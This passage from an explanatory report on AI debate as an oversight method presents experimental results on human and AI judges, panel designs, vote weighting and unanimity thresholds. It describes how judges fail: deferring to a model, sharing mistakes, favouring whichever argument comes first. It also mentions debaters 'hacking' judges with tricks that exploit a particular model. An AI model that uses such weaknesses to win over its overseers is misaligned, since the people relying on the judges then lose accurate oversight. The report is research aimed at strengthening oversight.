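GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19), so neither group improved on accepting the model's answer. Their own research made them more confident in the model even when it was wrong, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

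Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not.

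That strategy can look like supervision. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions and would guess the rest. Alone, the person scores 60%. If they defer to the model whenever they do not know the answer, they score 80%, more than the model alone, but they catch none of its mistakes on the questions they could not answer themselves. Their advantage over the model disappears as questions get harder.

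Deference also undermines the case for having several judges. If three people all accept the model's answer whenever they are unsure, they make the same mistakes and their majority is no better than one of them. Recchia and colleagues have not tested whether a full debate overcomes this problem. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone scored 75%. People who could chat with the model scored 69%, significantly less than the model alone (p = 0.003). Those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone (p = 0.37).

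Judges should therefore not know which answer the AI system originally gave. They could also record their own answer before reading the debate, as participants did in the 2026 experiment, so the developer can see what changed their minds.

### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but the 2026 results for them are mixed. These are the results for five AI models judging alone, each on 190 to 198 debates:

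| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

Three small open models all lost accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little to add. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers then instructed half of the judges to hold the false general belief. Over 396 judgments each, debate now improved GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001), but made no significant difference to the other three. The researchers also told judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some results may reflect how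 a model handled conflicting instructions.

The researchers built panels from judges with these assigned beliefs. The uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models and also gave each judge an invented religion, gender and other personal traits. The table shows what happened when judges discussed the question after reading the debate:

| Panel | Decisions | Right after debate | Right after discussion | p |
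|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, forced to agree | 386 | 49.0% | 44.0% | 0.022 |
| Three copies, free to differ | 1,188 | 50.5% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| Seven copies, free to differ | 2,772 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 0.13 |
| Three mixed judges, free to differ | 1,188 | 59.5% | 63.1% | 0.10 |
| Seven mixed judges, free to differ | 2,772 | 58.3% | 64.3% | 0.006 |

Forcing three copies to agree did the most harm, mainly in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Three copies that voted without discussion reached 53.8% accuracy, or 55.3% with weighted votes. Neither result was significantly better than the same panels' accuracy before the debate (p = 1.0 for both, 396 panels each), but both were significantly better than forced agreement. Using seven judges instead of three did not significantly improve any method.

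Judges in the minority were much more likely than those in the majority to change their answer. Whether being right protected them depended on the panel:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

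The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones when the judges are alike. The evidence is thin, since the gap was not significant in panels of three identical judges (p = 0.55). The difference between uniform and mixed panels was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Mixed panels varied both the judges' models and their invented traits, so it is unclear which helped.

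### Choosing judges and counting votes

Independent votes are the best starting point for a panel because they take little compute and preserve whatever independence the judges have. In training, a debater's reward can be the share of votes it wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used this reward in their experiments, but all eight votes came from one model and so shared its consistent mistakes.

Adding weaker judges may help less than finding a better one. If judges err independently, the best weight for the vote of a judge who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first should outvote five judges of the second kind. A developer can estimate these probabilities by testing judges on questions with known answers.

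Weighting judges by their stated confidence is reasonable for people but risky for AI models. In the 2026 panels, AI judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief than in answers that did not. Judges assigned a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right.

Discussion makes most sense when a mixed panel has split on a question. The developer should keep the judges' first votes and let them keep disagreeing, because a lone dissenter may be the only one who has seen the flaw. If the panel remains divided, a stronger judge or a person can decide the question.

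A developer choosing judges for a panel should check how often they get the same questions wrong. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, though people with opposite politics may make different ones. The developer should also test each candidate with the arguments in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. A panel of judges with that bias would tend to vote for whoever argued first.

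Voudouris and colleagues suggested a diverse jury as the remedy for judge hacking. Such a jury may be more effective if the developer draws its members at random for each debate. A trick that works on one model would then win few votes unless it also worked on the others. The 2026 experiment could not test this because it did not train the debaters.

The number of votes needed should depend on which mistake is worse. Suppose each of three independent judges approves 90% of good work and 30% of bad work:

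| Votes needed to approve | Good work approved | Bad work approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |

For code that could do serious damage, it may be worth rejecting a quarter of the good work to let through so little of the bad. Judges who vote separately and are rewarded for their own accuracy would have no reason to lie as Ann did, so a developer could require unanimity and still get honest votes.
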